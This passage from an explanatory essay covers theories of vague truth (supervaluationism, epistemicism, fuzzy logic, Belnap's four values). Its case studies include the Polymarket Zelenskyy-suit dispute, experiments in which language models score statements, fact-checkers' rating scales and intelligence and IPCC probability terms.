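| Some number of grains is the smallest heap | True | True | True | True |

"25 grains make a heap or they do not" comes out true because one half of it is true on every exact meaning of "heap", though not always the same half. Łukasiewicz's and Kleene's truth tables would leave it undecided.

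Fine's rule blocks the sorites argument. The premises about 19 and 20 grains, 29 and 30, and 39 and 40 are neither true nor false, and an argument needs true premises to establish its conclusion. The general claim that one grain never makes a difference is false, because on every exact meaning some single grain does make a difference.

The last row of the table is harder to accept. It is true that some number of grains is the smallest that makes a heap, but this is not true of any particular number. Supervaluationists answer that this does not commit them to a sharp boundary, which would require a particular number. Rosanna Keefe grants that the result is counterintuitive but thinks it is worth accepting because the theory as a whole does better than its rivals.

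Timothy Williamson raised a more damaging objection in *Vagueness* (1994). It relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's principle that the sentence "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

1. Either 25 grains make a heap or they do not.
2. If they do, the sentence "25 grains make a heap" is true.
3. If they do not, the sentence "25 grains do not make a heap" is true.
4. So one of the two sentences is true, and there is no gap.

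Supervaluationists accept the first step, so they have to reject the second or third. They can still let people infer "that claim is true" from an established claim, because an established claim is true on every exact meaning. But they can't allow the "if" version, which also covers claims nobody could establish. This reply is consistent and keeps the laws of classical logic, but it gives up some of its rules of inference. For example, in classical logic, anyone who can derive Q from P may assert "if P then Q", and supervaluationists lose that rule once their language can describe claims as definitely true.

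It is also unclear which exact meanings are acceptable. With the three in the table, a pile of 19 grains is definitely not a heap, a pile of 20 is borderline, and a pile of 40 is definitely a heap. The theory was supposed to avoid a sharp line, but these meanings create two. Nobody believes that borderline heaps begin at exactly 20 grains, so "borderline" seems to have borderline cases of its own. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

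Supervaluationists can reply that "acceptable" is vague, and that a theory of vague language may use vague words. Critics will ask where the borderline cases of "acceptable" begin, and can repeat the question at each further level. Wright considers higher-order vagueness an illusion. Raffman observes that ordinary speakers don't talk about "borderline borderline cases". Defenders of higher-order vagueness answer that people avoid such phrases because they are confusing, even though they make sense.

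The first reply seems better, since any exact starting point for "borderline" would be as arbitrary as one for "heap". If it is right, two careful graders can disagree about whether a claim is indeterminate.

### Epistemicism

Williamson's view, called epistemicism, is that some exact number of grains makes the smallest heap, but we cannot know which number. On this view, one premise of the sorites argument is false, and every borderline claim is true or false, which preserves bivalence and every rule of classical logic.

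Most people first object that nothing could fix the line at 30 grains instead of 31, since nobody chose it. Williamson answers that a word's meaning depends on how all its speakers are disposed to use it. These dispositions can fix a line that no speaker chose, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out, much as small disturbances affect the weather weeks later. Raffman objects that this adds to the mystery, because the lines, the pattern of use and the rule that connects them are all unknowable.

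Williamson separately argues that we can't find the line because knowledge needs a margin for error, which cases next to the line lack. Suppose the line is at 30 grains, and Ann correctly says that a pile of exactly 30 is a heap. If people had used the word "heap" slightly differently, the line would have been at 31. Ann would not have noticed the change, so she would still have called the pile a heap and been wrong. She is right only by luck, so she doesn't know that the pile is a heap.

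Hartry Field also pointed out that if old age has a first day, a person might fear that it is today, yet no reasonable person has this fear. An epistemicist can explain this with a series of bets. If a woman bets against each of 5,000 candidate days, she must lose one bet, because otherwise she would never become old. She should therefore give the days an average probability of 1 in 5,000, which is too small to worry about.

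The calculation explains why the fear would be weak, but Field argues that the fear makes no sense at all. Opponents such as Stephen Schiffer also deny that ordinary probability applies to borderline cases.

Epistemicists have less trouble than supervaluationists with borderline cases of "borderline". They hold that a borderline case is one in which we cannot know the answer, and we need not know exactly which cases those are. Their theory has one sharp boundary, whose location we cannot know, whereas supervaluationists have to explain away two apparent boundaries, one at each end of the borderline cases. However, epistemicists must accept that words have exact meanings that no evidence could ever reveal. If they are right, "25 grains make a heap" is either true or false, but nobody could justify choosing either answer.

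### Did President Zelenskyy wear a suit?

In 2025, traders traded about $242 million in bets on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit. He was known for wearing military-style clothes. When a reporter in the Oval Office asked on 28 February why he wasn't wearing a suit, he said he would wear a *kostium* after the war. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* explains that this Ukrainian word can also mean a uniform or a coordinated outfit, and that many traders at first treated a bet on the suit as a bet on peace.

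The bets were on Polymarket, a prediction market where a "Yes" share pays $1 if the market resolves to "Yes" and nothing if it resolves to "No". The contract, reproduced in Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, would resolve to "Yes" if Zelenskyy was "photographed or videotaped wearing a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025 ET", and otherwise to "No". The images had to be authentic, and they had to be taken and released within that period. The decision would be based on "a consensus of credible reporting". The contract did not define "suit".

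On 24 June Zelenskyy came to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. He had worn the same outfit in Berlin on 28 May, when it drew less attention. According to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, the New York Post, in a headline, and an account using Polymarket's name both called it a suit. Protos describes the account as official, while 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* describes it as community-run. Some traders agreed that the outfit was a suit, but others objected that it lacked traditional elements such as a tie or a matching set, according to *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026).

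Both sides accepted the photographs and agreed on who wore the jacket and when. They disagreed partly about an unknown fact, whether the jacket and trousers matched, which a tailor might have settled. But a tailor could not have settled whether a suit needs a tie. Zelenskyy wore a suit on some acceptable exact meanings of the word and not on others, so by Fine's rule the claim that he wore one is neither true nor false. An epistemicist would say that one side was right but could not know it.

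Polymarket leaves disputed outcomes to a service called UMA. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a bond, and the proposal stands unless somebody challenges it with a bond of their own. A dispute can go to a vote among the holders of UMA's digital tokens, who first submit sealed votes and then reveal them. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that a vote takes 48 to 96 hours. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* explains that holders with more tokens have more votes, and that those who vote with the minority pay a penalty.

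The first proposal was "Yes". Three votes followed, and Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results.

| Dispute | "No suit yet" | "No" | "Yes" | "Unknown / 50-50" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 92.74% | – | 7.26% | – |
| 30 June | 93.76% | 0.24% | 6.00% | – |
| 4 July | 1.30% | 93.25% | 5.44% | 0.02% |

The market resolved to "No" on 8 July. More than 57 per cent of the trading, or about $138 million, took place in the last six days, after the market should have settled, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. The photographs had been public for days by then, so these traders were in effect forecasting the vote. (The $242 million counts a share every time it changes hands, so it overstates what people stood to lose. Struct gives an even higher total, $275 million, from 8,800 traders.)

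The 93 per cent majority is weaker evidence about the clothes than it looks, because voters in the minority pay a penalty and so each voter does best by guessing how the others will vote. The Defiant reported that UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, which gave voters a precedent to follow. A few large holders can also decide a vote. According to Mint, the ten largest digital wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes, and in nearly one dispute in five over the year to spring 2026 at least one voter had money on the outcome. Those figures cover UMA's disputes in general and don't show that anyone rigged the suit vote. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur rejected claims of manipulation.

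The contract's "otherwise" clause is another reason not to read the result as a finding about the jacket. "No" covered every case that was not a "Yes", including one with no answer. Suppose a second contract asked "Will Zelenskyy get to July without wearing a suit?" and also resolved to "No" unless the answer was clearly yes. A voter who thought the outfit was neither a suit nor not a suit could correctly vote "No" on both. The two payouts would be consistent, but reading both results as findings would imply that he both did and did not wear a suit.

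The market's resolution to "No" is an institutional fact in Searle's sense, because Polymarket and its users had accepted a rule that the vote counts as the outcome. The vote did not change what "suit" means for anyone else.

The losing traders had a better argument from the contract's wording than from the clothes themselves. The contract referred to "a consensus of credible reporting", so the outcome depended on what journalists wrote. Vuk Digital's *When 50+ News Outlets Say Yes, But the Market Says No* (2025), a partisan compilation, claims that more than 50 major outlets described the outfit as a suit. If that is right, "Yes" was arguably the correct ruling under the contract, even if the claim about the clothes has no answer. But "consensus" and "credible" are vague too, and a journalist who writes "suit" in a headline may not have considered whether the word applies.

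A similar dispute arose in June 2026 over a market where traders had bet $345 million on a "permanent" peace deal between the United States and Iran (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). The two countries had agreed on a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (NEWSru.co.il) reports that the market closed as "Yes" and that some of the losers planned to go to court.

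A prediction market can also go wrong when the facts and the wording are both clear. According to *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), the organisers of the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but Polymarket's system allowed only one outcome to be "True", so it could not record that both had won.

During the last days of the suit market, "Yes" shares never traded above 20 cents. That price reflected how traders expected the token holders to vote. Someone who thought the outfit was halfway to being a suit had no reason to pay 50 cents for a share if they expected a "No" vote.

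## Does truth come in degrees, or only confidence?

A trader who thought Zelenskyy's outfit was halfway to being a suit might say that "He wore a suit" was half true. Many defenders of bivalence would object that confidence and precision come in degrees, but an exactly stated claim is either true or false.

### The case for plain true and false

According to Haack (2005) in *The Unity of Truth and the Plurality of Truths*, a claim is true if things are as it describes them, whether or not anyone believes it or has good evidence for it. Suppose one witness saw a car run a red light and five more come forward later. A juror should become more confident, but what the car did has not changed. On this view, any grade between true and false describes the speaker's evidence or wording.

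Some claims seem partly true only because they leave out a place or a date, as "January is a summer month" does. Haack gives the example of a legal rule that courts may hear novel scientific evidence only if experts in the field generally accept it. The rule applied in Florida's state courts until a 2001 ruling made its status unclear, and it does not apply in US federal courts.

Haack also paraphrases everyday talk of degrees of truth. "That's partly true" means that part of the claim is true, and "that's approximately true" means that the claim would be true if "approximately" were added. "Partially true" can also mean "part of the truth", as Haack (2011) explains in *The Whole Truth and Nothing but the Truth*. For example, a press release that reports a drug's benefits but omits its side effects may mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

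Haack called the paraphrases a conjecture in 1979. In *Deviant Logic, Fuzzy Logic*, a review of her collected papers, Varzi complains that 17 years later she still had not argued for the conjecture. The paraphrase works well for "The shop is 500 metres away", since most speakers mean "approximately 500 metres". It works less well for "He is tall", because nobody means "He is approximately tall". A defender of bivalence can replace the sentence with "He is 1.75 metres tall, to the nearest centimetre", which is true or false but makes a different claim.

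Haack's main target was fuzzy logic, which the engineer Lotfi Zadeh developed from the 1960s. Grunfeld, in *Haack On Fuzzy Logic*, explains that Zadeh's system has two stages. The first lets a word such as "tall" apply to people to different degrees, from 0 to 1. The second treats "true" itself as vague, with values such as "very true" and "not very true". Haack's objections to degrees of truth concern the second stage. She also argues that fuzzy logic does not avoid artificial precision. Ruling that a man of 1.75 metres is tall to degree 0.5 rather than 0.52 is arbitrary, like ruling that only people over six feet are tall.

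### The case for degrees

Nicholas Smith argues in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008) that no theory can explain vague words without degrees of truth. He defines a word as vague if applying it to very similar cases produces claims that are very similar in truth. Suppose a row of men ranges in height from 1.50 metres to 2 metres, each man a millimetre taller than the last. If there are only two truth values, a single millimetre somewhere in the row must turn "He is tall" from wholly false to wholly true. Adding a third value, "neither", only replaces that one jump with two. With many degrees of truth, the claim can become truer gradually.

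Epistemicists, who believe in hidden cut-offs, will reject Smith's definition because it rules out their view from the start. Smith answers the complaint about artificial precision by arguing that the way people use "tall" leaves many assignments of degrees acceptable. But he then has to say which assignments are acceptable, just as supervaluationists have to say which exact meanings are acceptable.

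Haack's definition of truth leaves open whether truth comes in degrees. If "He is tall" is true when he is tall, and being tall comes in degrees, then the claim's truth seems to come in degrees too. She needs a further argument that truth has a cut-off even though tallness doesn't.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a broader case for degrees of truth. He lists four reasons to call a statement "kind of true": its words are vague, it is an approximation, it is true in one context but not another, or it barely makes sense. In an example he borrows, someone says there is water in the fridge and, when asked where, replies that it is in the cells of the eggplant. Ngo thinks these cases count against the common assumption that credences attach to claims that are each either true or false.

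Ngo also shows that reasoning from a mostly true claim can lead to an absurd one. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and every point on a sphere's surface is the same distance from its centre. Together, these imply that every point on the Earth's surface is the same distance from its centre, which sounds absurd because it would mean there are no mountains. He concludes that we should judge a model of the Earth as a whole rather than grade its sentences one at a time.

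Ngo concedes that one scale may be too simple for his four cases, and that he can't define what it measures. An opponent can add that each case already has a better description than a degree of truth. The error in "The shop is 500 metres away" can be stated in metres, and whether the water in the eggplant counts depends on what the speaker meant. Vague words are the hardest of the four to describe this way, so they are the strongest argument for degrees of truth.

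### Tall and not tall

A degree of truth is different from a credence even when both are 0.5. *Deleting paradoxes with fuzzy logic* points out that a person who calls her mother half Irish is not expressing doubt about whether her mother was Irish. The two kinds of number also combine differently. Suppose that "He is tall" is true to degree 0.5. The most common fuzzy logic keeps Łukasiewicz's rules, by which "and" takes the lower value, so "He is tall and he is not tall" has the value

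min(0.5, 1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

Now suppose that "tall" means "over 1.80 metres" and that someone who hasn't seen the man has a credence of 0.5 that he is tall. Their credence that he is both tall and not tall should be 0, because no height would make both true.

Critics such as Kit Fine count the value of 0.5 against fuzzy logic, since a contradiction seems wholly false even when the man is a borderline case. Some defenders reply that ordinary speakers are less sure of this than philosophers are. Sam Alxatib and Jeff Pelletier found in 2011 that many people would accept "tall and not tall" as describing a man of middling height. Smith is wary of such surveys because, he suggests, people can be fully competent with the word "tall" without having a settled way to judge such an odd sentence. Their answers may therefore be poor evidence for either side.

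Other defenders change the rule for "and". The table shows what four systems give when "He is tall" has the value 0.5.

| Rule for "A and B" | Tall and not tall | Tall and tall | Tall or not tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lower value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The product of the values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The sum of the values minus 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Edgington's verities | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

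The third rule makes the contradiction wholly false, but it also makes "He is tall and he is tall" wholly false, when that should be as true as "He is tall". As Prior showed in his objection to Łukasiewicz, no rule that uses only the values of the two parts can avoid this problem. Fuzzy logicians can answer that English has more than one kind of "and", but they then need a principled way to tell which one a speaker is using.

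Dorothy Edgington avoids the problem by giving up the assumption that the values of the parts are enough. She calls her degrees of truth verities, and they follow the rules of probability although they don't measure uncertainty:

verity of (A and B) = verity of A × verity of B given A.

The last term is the verity B would have if we decided to count A as true. If we count the man as tall, "He is not tall" has verity 0 and "He is tall" has verity 1. The two compounds therefore have verities of 0.5 × 0 = 0 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

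Edgington argues that her rule also gives better results when no contradiction is involved. Suppose one ball is clearly red and borderline small, while another is borderline on both counts. Someone asked for a small red ball should fetch the first. Under the "lower value" rule, "It is small and red" has the value 0.5 for both balls. Under hers, it has 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second, if the ball's size has no bearing on whether to count it as red.

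Verities explain why the argument about the heap is tempting. In a valid argument, the conclusion's shortfall from 1 can't exceed the total shortfall of the premises. A hundred premises that each have verity 0.99 all look true, but their shortfalls add up to 1, so the conclusion can be wholly false. The drawback is that "Some number of grains is the smallest heap" has verity 1, although no statement that a particular number is the smallest heap has a verity close to 1. Supervaluationists also have to accept this result.

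A person can be unsure about a vague claim both because they don't know the facts and because the case may be borderline. Smith proposes that a credence should be the average degree of truth a person expects. Suppose a man is equally likely to be 1.75 metres tall, which makes "He is tall" true to degree 0.5, or 1.95 metres, which makes it fully true. The credence would then be (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.75. But the number alone doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. Someone would have a credence of 0.5 in "He is tall" if the man were known to be borderline, and also if he were equally likely to be clearly tall or clearly not tall. Measuring him would help only in the second case. A grader who writes 0.5 should therefore state whether it means doubt or a borderline case.

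### Closeness to the truth

A claim can be false but close to the truth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' first figure for payroll jobs in March 2025 was about 0.6 per cent above its revised figure. If the revised figure is right, the first was false. A guess of 16 million would also be false, but far less useful. A reader can be certain that both figures are wrong, so the difference between them is not one of confidence. It is not one of vagueness either, because "159,275,000 jobs", unlike "tall", has no borderline cases.

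Isaac Asimov argued in "The Relativity of Wrong" (1989) that theories can be wrong to different degrees. He was replying to a student who had told him that every century's theories turn out to be wrong. Asimov agreed that the Earth is neither flat nor a perfect sphere, but he thought it a worse mistake to treat these errors as equal. A flat Earth would have no curvature, while a perfect sphere of the Earth's size would curve by about 8 inches to the mile. For the real Earth, which bulges at the equator, he gave a range of 7.973 to 8.027 inches to the mile. The error in the sphere theory is about 300 times smaller than the error in the flat one.

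Closeness to the truth has proved hard to define for whole theories. Karl Popper proposed in 1963 that theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A implies every truth that B implies and no falsehood that B does not, and does better on at least one of these counts. Pavel Tichý and David Miller showed in 1974 that this definition can never rank one false theory above another. Suppose A is false and implies a truth t that B does not. Since A is false, it also implies some falsehood f. It therefore implies "f and t", a falsehood that B does not imply, so A fails the second condition. A similar argument shows that a false theory can't imply fewer falsehoods than its rival without also losing a truth.

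Philosophers have since tried to measure distance from the truth directly, but the result depends on what they measure. If a room is 10 metres by 10, an estimate of 11 by 11 is closer on both sides than one of 12 by 8.5. But the true area is 100 square metres, and the second estimate gives 102 while the first gives 121. A carpet fitter and a heating engineer could reasonably rank the estimates differently. For a single figure, the simplest remedy is to report the error in the same units as the figure.

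### Belnap's four values

Some logicians record evidence for a claim separately from evidence against it. In 1977 Nuel Belnap described how a computer should reason when its sources may be incomplete or contradict one another. The computer marks each claim as "told true", "told false", both or neither. *On Many-logic modal structures and information-based logics* (2026) explains that "told" here just means that the computer has received information. A computer that receives one report that Zelenskyy wore a suit and another that he did not would mark the claim "both".

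"Both" describes the reports, so it does not imply that a claim can be true and false at once. A claim marked "told true" may also be false, because a single source may be wrong. In classical logic every claim follows from a contradiction, so two conflicting reports about a suit would let the computer conclude that Riga is in Estonia. Belnap's rules block that inference, so the computer can still reason about everything else.

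*A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) describes two orders in which Belnap put the four values. In the order of truth, "told false" is at the bottom, "told true" is at the top, and the other two are in between. In the order of information, "neither" is at the bottom and "both" is at the top. A second report can therefore give a computer more information but leave it further from deciding whether a claim is true.

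The rule for "and" follows from the reports the computer has received. Suppose it has conflicting reports about claim A and none about claim B. It has been told that A is false, which is enough to count "A and B" as told false. It has not been told that B is true, so it can't count "A and B" as told true. "A and B" is therefore plain "told false", although neither A nor B has that value.

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, tried this approach with a language model as the source. They asked six models to verify proposed answers to benchmark questions and, in a separate prompt, to refute them. The two test sets had 400 answers each, half of them correct. The models both verified and refuted about 30 per cent of the answers, and neither verified nor refuted 11 to 20 per cent.

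These questions had reference answers, so the high rate of "both" mostly reflects the models' inconsistency, which is also how Allen and colleagues interpret it. It was still useful as a warning, because the larger models' accuracy score rose from 0.63 to 0.70 on one set and from 0.66 to 0.74 on the other when they counted only answers that a model had either verified or refuted, but not both. However, these models gave a usable verdict on fewer than 60 per cent of the answers and needed about twice as much computing. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may contradict themselves less often.

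### Three scores that need not add up to 1

Florentin Smarandache's neutrosophic logic gives a claim separate scores for truth, indeterminacy and falsity. Each score can range from 0 to 1 regardless of the others, so the total can be anything from 0 to 3. Smarandache and his colleagues use the term "hyper-truth" for a total above 1, which is impossible for the probabilities of three mutually exclusive outcomes.

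In *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) asked four older OpenAI models to score five statements, five times each. In 66 of the 100 gradings, the scores added up to more than 1. The rate was highest, at 95 per cent, for the statement that lying to save an innocent life is morally right and wrong at the same time. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache acknowledge that they invited such totals by telling the models in the prompt that the scores were independent and need not sum to 1.

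They also compare the 66 per cent with a benchmark of 50, because they say half of all possible triples have a total above 1. In fact five sixths do, since the triples with a total of 1 or less fill a corner of the unit cube with a volume of one sixth. Someone who picked three scores at random would produce "hyper-truth" 83 per cent of the time, more often than the models did. Models don't pick scores at random, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that they have a special tendency to see conflict.

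In *From Scalars to Tensors*, Mason (2026) ran a similar test on models from five other companies and found totals above 1 in 84 per cent of gradings. He does not call it a direct replication because the original prompts were unpublished and he had to write his own. One statement was the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which seems to be false if it is true and true if it is false. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored it 0.5 for truth, 1 for indeterminacy and 0.5 for falsity every time. DeepSeek V3 always gave 0.5 for all three, and Llama 4 Maverick always gave 0, 1 and 0. If the scores measured a feature of the sentence, at least two of these models were wrong, and there is no agreed way to tell which.

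Another model, Mistral Medium 3.1, usually scored both the liar sentence and "The number of stars in the universe is even" as 0, 1 and 0. The second sentence is a standard example of ignorance, since by bivalence it is true or false if the number is finite. Mason concludes that three numbers can't express a distinction the model makes internally. A simpler explanation is that the model gave both sentences an indeterminacy score of 1 because the prompt defined indeterminacy as the degree to which a truth value is "unknown, undetermined, or inherently uncertain", which covers both cases.

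Mason then had the models list what they could not evaluate and why. Each model's descriptions for these two sentences shared less than 10 per cent of their words. This is weak evidence that the models distinguish paradox from ignorance, because a text about stars will share few words with one about self-reference anyway. A better test would compare two unknown facts on different subjects, such as the number of stars and the number of grains in a jar.

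The scores are not arbitrary, though. For obvious truths such as "2 + 2 = 4", the average indeterminacy fell from 0.74 to 0.03. When Mason dropped the scores and asked what made each statement hard to judge, the models raised all ten main difficulties they had listed before. Asking in words, without scores, may therefore be enough.

Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026), in *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, looked for the three scores inside a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. They translated the model's internal activity into the words it was inclined to produce, then added up the probability of words such as "correct", "wrong" and "maybe". When a prompt contained conflicting evidence about a claim, words of refutation were more than a thousand times as probable as in simple factual prompts.

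They then repeated the test with the same sentence pattern but two sources that agreed. Words of refutation still rose by a factor of several hundred or more, so most of the effect came from the grammar of the prompt. The model also hedged as much about true beliefs as about false ones, which ruled out a second apparent finding, that it hedged about false beliefs in particular. In 17 of 20 cases it stated a verdict as soon as it could continue the text, which counted against a third, that it formed a verdict and then hid it.

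One result survived the controls. The balance between refutation and support leaned towards refutation when the second source denied the claim, and towards support when it agreed. Its sign identified the condition in 35 of 40 prompts. However, the denied claims were true, and the source denying them was the less reliable one, so the balance followed what the model had just read even when that was wrong. The balance is also a single number and, as Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge, would be the same if the three scores had to sum to 1.

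None of these tests shows that independent scores for truth and falsity measure a feature of the claim itself. The scores depend heavily on the prompt and the model, and both can be high because sources conflict, a word is vague or the scoring is inconsistent. When sources disagree, separate records of the evidence for and against a claim are still worth keeping, provided readers take them only as records of evidence.

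### "Nothing is certain"

Some claims about the world are much more doubtful than others, even if none deserves a credence of exactly 1. We should expect about one false claim among 10,000 that each deserve a credence of 0.9999, but about 1,400 among 10,000 that each deserve 0.86, the probability the WMO gave for a year warmer than 2024. An editor who answers a complaint about a false accusation of theft by saying that "nothing is certain" has not explained whether the chance of error was one in ten thousand or three in ten.

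## How do fact-checkers, analysts and scientists label uncertain claims?

Most people who grade claims for a living choose from a short list of words, although an editor could instead give readers a probability, as the WMO does. Fact-checkers, intelligence analysts, climate scientists and doctors have all published rules for what their words mean. Some of their lists mix several kinds of uncertainty on one scale.

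### Fact-checkers' verdicts

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site launched in 2007, rates politicians' statements on a six-level scale called the Truth-O-Meter. Its founder, Bill Adair, explains the ratings in *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013).

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
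| Half True | Partly accurate, but leaves out important details or takes things out of context |
| Mostly False | Has some truth in it, but ignores critical facts that would give a different impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

The steps on this scale measure more than one thing. A "Mostly True" statement is as accurate as a "True" one but less complete, and a "Pants on Fire" statement is not only false but absurd.

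PolitiFact's "Half True" rating covers several different problems. A minister might say that unemployment fell and wages rose when only unemployment fell. PolitiFact looks at each part of such a statement but gives the whole a single rating, and "Half True" would be a natural choice. It would also suit a minister's correct claim that crime fell by 10 per cent last year if the minister didn't mention that it had doubled the year before. An editor may be tempted to use "Half True" when two good surveys disagree about whether crime fell at all, because PolitiFact's definitions don't mention split evidence and offer no other rating for it.

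The claim about unemployment and wages should be split in two, the claim about last year's crime needs the missing figure, and the disputed claim needs a better survey. A reader who sees only "Half True" can't tell which of these fixes a claim needs.

Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, examined a random sample of 858 of the site's articles. In 279 of them (33 per cent), PolitiFact had given one rating to a statement that made several claims. They also counted 92 articles (11 per cent) in which PolitiFact had rated claims they considered uncheckable under their own strict criteria, such as vague claims and claims about the future. Fact-checkers can still assess whether the evidence supports a forecast before its outcome is known.

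Nieminen and Sankari recommend rating each claim separately. Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler, whose criticism of fact-checkers inspired this rule, think that claims sometimes make sense only when taken together. For example, a politician might compare the average salaries of politicians and teachers using figures that are correct but not comparable. Rating the whole sentence "Half True" could make readers think that one of the figures is wrong. Nieminen and Sankari would avoid this by rating the comparison as a separate claim.

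Adair concedes in Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022) that reducing a complex article to a rating such as "Half True" is subjective, but he defends the ratings as a service to people who won't read a thousand words. Some newsrooms instead publish "fact briefs" that answer yes or no, according to Reporters' Lab. A yes or no is clearer if the editor has chosen a question that has such an answer, but a question like "Did the patients improve?" would still be hard to answer that way.

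The wording of a rating matters too. PolitiFact's "Barely True" rating made up 13 per cent of its national ratings. In July 2011, PolitiFact renamed it "Mostly False" after many readers complained that the old name put too much emphasis on "true" (Adair, 2011, *A change in the meter*).

### Separate labels for separate problems

FactCheckNI, a fact-checking organisation in Northern Ireland, at first gave no ratings and let readers draw their own conclusions. It adopted seven verdicts after researchers asked it to categorise its results. Four are "accurate", "accurate with considerations", "inaccurate with considerations" and "inaccurate". "Considerations" are points the reader should know about, and FactCheckNI stresses that they do not measure how true a claim is.

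The other three verdicts fall outside the scale from accurate to inaccurate. "Unsubstantiated" means there is too little information to support or reject the claim. "Mixture" means its parts deserve different verdicts. "It's complicated" is for claims so open to interpretation that no other verdict fits, for instance when people agree on the facts but put them in competing narratives.

FactCheckNI counts a number as accurate if it is within a margin of error. In its example, five people are sitting in a room, and the answers "four", "five" and "six" are all accurate. How close a number must be to the truth depends on its purpose. "Four" may be good enough for ordering coffee but not for a fire warden counting people out of a building.

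AVeriTeC, a data set for testing automated fact-checking, has four labels: "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". Michael Schlichtkrull, Zhijiang Guo and Andreas Vlachos published it in 2023. It contains 4,568 claims that 50 organisations had checked. The fourth label covers claims with good evidence on both sides and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving something out. The table compares the three schemes.

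| Problem with the claim | PolitiFact | FactCheckNI | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part is true and another false | One overall rating, such as "Half True" | "Mixture" | No separate label |
| It leaves out something important | "Mostly True", "Half True" or "Mostly False" | "Accurate" or "inaccurate", "with considerations" | "Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" |
| The evidence conflicts | No separate rating | No separate verdict | "Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" |
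| There is too little evidence | No separate rating | "Unsubstantiated" | "Not enough evidence" |
| It is open to several interpretations | No separate rating | "It's complicated" | No separate label |

Even when a rating system has many labels, more than one can fit the same claim. For example, "mixture" and "unsubstantiated" both apply to a claim with one true part and one part that nobody has evidence for. The fact-checker must then choose between them, unless they label each part separately.

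### Words for probability

Intelligence analysts mostly write about matters they can't yet check. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives them seven probability terms in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) also defines seven probability terms, for use by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

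| ODNI term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

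The same word can mean different things on the two scales. The WMO's 86 per cent chance of a year warmer than 2024 is "very likely" by ODNI's definition but only "likely" by the IPCC's. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an event with a probability of 95 per cent is both "likely" and "very likely". A reader who sees "likely" may wrongly conclude that the scientists ruled out a probability above 90 per cent.

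If a term has a fixed probability range, someone can later check whether the events it described happened about as often as the range implies. Without one, analysts whose "very likely" events happened only half the time could say that this was what they had meant.

### Why likelihood and confidence are separate

Both organisations use one scale for likelihood, the probability of an event, and another for confidence, which reflects how good the basis for a judgement is.

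A coin shows why one number isn't enough. Suppose that Maya and Leo have a bent coin and start with no idea how it is biased, so that they treat every possible long-run share of heads as equally probable. After h heads in n tosses, the probability they should give to heads on the next toss is

(h + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Maya has watched 1,000 tosses, of which 500 came up heads, so her probability of heads is 501 ÷ 1,002, or 50 per cent. Leo has watched none, so his is 1 ÷ 2, also 50 per cent. They then watch ten more tosses together, all heads. Maya's probability rises to 511 ÷ 1,012, or 50.5 per cent. Leo's rises to 11 ÷ 12, or 92 per cent.

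Before those ten tosses, Maya and Leo should have accepted the same bets on the first toss. But they should have disagreed about the chance of ten heads in a row, which was about 1 in 1,000 for Maya and 1 in 11 for Leo. Leo also had much more reason to pay for a few trial tosses before betting. So someone deciding whether to act now or wait for more evidence needs to know which kind of 50 per cent an adviser means.

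For coins, probabilities alone can express confidence, because a full list of Maya's and Leo's probabilities for every sequence of tosses would show how their confidence differs. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore prefer a full probability distribution when scientists have enough information for one. Confidence levels are for the many findings where scientists lack that information.

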